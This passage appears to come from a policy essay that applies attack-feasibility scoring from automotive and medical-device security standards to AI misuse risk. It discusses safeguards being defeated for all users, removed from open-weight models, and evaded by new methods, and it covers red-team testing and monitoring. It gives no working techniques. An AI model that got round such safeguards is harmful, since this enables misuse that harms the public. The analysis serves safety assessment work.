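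The number of people willing to attack matters more for AI than for most vehicle attacks, because a public model may have millions of users. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. The attack potential is the same whether there is one attempt or 20. A developer can partly allow for this by reporting how many people have the skill and equipment the attack still requires, but it is harder to estimate how many of them would try. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper on SaferAI's models of cyber attacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report that experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success. Leaving the number of attackers out of the score at least avoids this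 source of disagreement.

The harm can also extend far beyond the users of one product. The top impact level in ISO/SAE 21434 covers a fatal crash, and the top of FDA's severity scale is the death of a patient. AI developers worry about attacks that kill thousands. Because impact and feasibility are rated separately, a developer can add higher impact levels without changing how it scores effort. The developer would also need a new matrix to combine the two ratings. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with very low feasibility never has a risk value above 2, which would be hard to defend for an attack that could cause a pandemic.

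Breier and Hou account for widespread harm in another way, by requiring stronger evidence when a successful attack on one component would also work on others. If the impact would also be serious, the carmaker needs test results it can review itself rather than just a supplier's summary. A method that defeats a model's safeguards usually works for every user, so under this rule AI developers would nearly always have to show their test results.

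A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards. A carmaker, by contrast, can offer an update, and a developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw the model. FDA's rule that a low rating should hold for a device's whole life suggests that developers should rate a published model assuming no safeguards and a capable user, over all the years in which people might use it. But that requires forecasting what other people will build with the model, and if the forecast is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. Zhang considers it especially urgent to state assumptions about attackers before releasing such models.

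Finally, feasibility doesn't measure motive. AI developers can see what users ask for, which gives them some evidence of motive that pump makers lack. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on such evidence when they examined 12,000 cases. A developer could report trends in attempted misuse beside the feasibility rating, much as NIST's guide rates the likelihood that an attack is started separately from the likelihood that it succeeds. The record will be incomplete, because careful attackers disguise their requests and nobody sees what people do with downloaded model weights.

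### What regulatory practice suggests for AI developers

FDA expects a device maker to submit its scoring method and acceptance criteria along with its ratings. An AI developer has even more reason to set its method and criteria before it tests a model, because by the time the results arrive it will know how much a delay would cost. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers register their analysis before they see the data. The developer's plan would specify the attacks, the attacker's skill and budget, the baseline tools and the points for each level.

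If developers also used the same factors, outsiders could compare their results. Zhang gives a cautionary example from finance, where six agencies rate companies on environmental and social issues. Their ratings correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement), partly because the agencies measure different things.

Developers should also rate each attack with and without safeguards, just as FDA asks device makers to describe risk before and after mitigation. A single rating of "low" could mean that the model wouldn't help an attacker, or that it would help a great deal if one filter failed. The second model needs much closer monitoring.

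Where evidence is missing, the developer would assume the worst case. Breier and Hou do the same when they give an untested chip no credit for resisting attack. They cite a protection against single-bit faults that failed because a laser usually changed several bits at once. An AI developer with a new filter would likewise use the rating for the model without safeguards until a red team had tested the filter. This could make harmless models look dangerous until the test was done, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

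A rating also needs conditions for reopening it. Breier and Hou reopen a rating when the design changes, when different attackers become relevant, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. For an AI model, the equivalents would include a new way to evade safeguards, a large fall in the price of computing power, and software that lets the model carry out longer tasks. A fixed review date would help catch improvements too gradual to notice from any single event.

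The last suggestion is for outside testers of AI models to try some low-rated attacks, chosen at random, without relying on the developer's reasons for the ratings. It comes from a weakness in UN Regulation 155, which directs vehicle testing towards the risks that the carmaker rated high, so a mistaken low rating may go unnoticed. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A few random tests can't prove that the low ratings are right either, but if several ratings turn out to be wrong, the developer's other low ratings deserve less trust.

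### Decisions that still need a probability

A developer can use feasibility to decide which of two attacks to address first, if they have the same impact and attract similar attackers, and to check whether a safeguard makes an attack harder. Feasibility alone isn't enough to decide whether the safeguard is worth having.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it blocks, and would help prevent an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worthwhile if it reduces the annual probability of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who knows only that the safeguard lowers attack feasibility from medium to low can't tell whether it reduces the probability by that much.

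A rough estimate is enough if all the experts' figures fall on the same side of one in 500. If they don't, the developer would do better to publish the range than to choose a figure in the middle.

Comparing different kinds of harm also requires probabilities. A developer with one safety budget has to divide it between risks such as frequent fraud and a very unlikely biological attack, and a regulator may have to weigh a model's benefits against both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm. It estimates the harm that would occur without AI, adds the harm that AI enables, and lets the result vary with how the developer releases the model. Feasibility scores could help estimate one part of that calculation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. An analyst would still have to estimate how many people will try and how much damage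 they would do.
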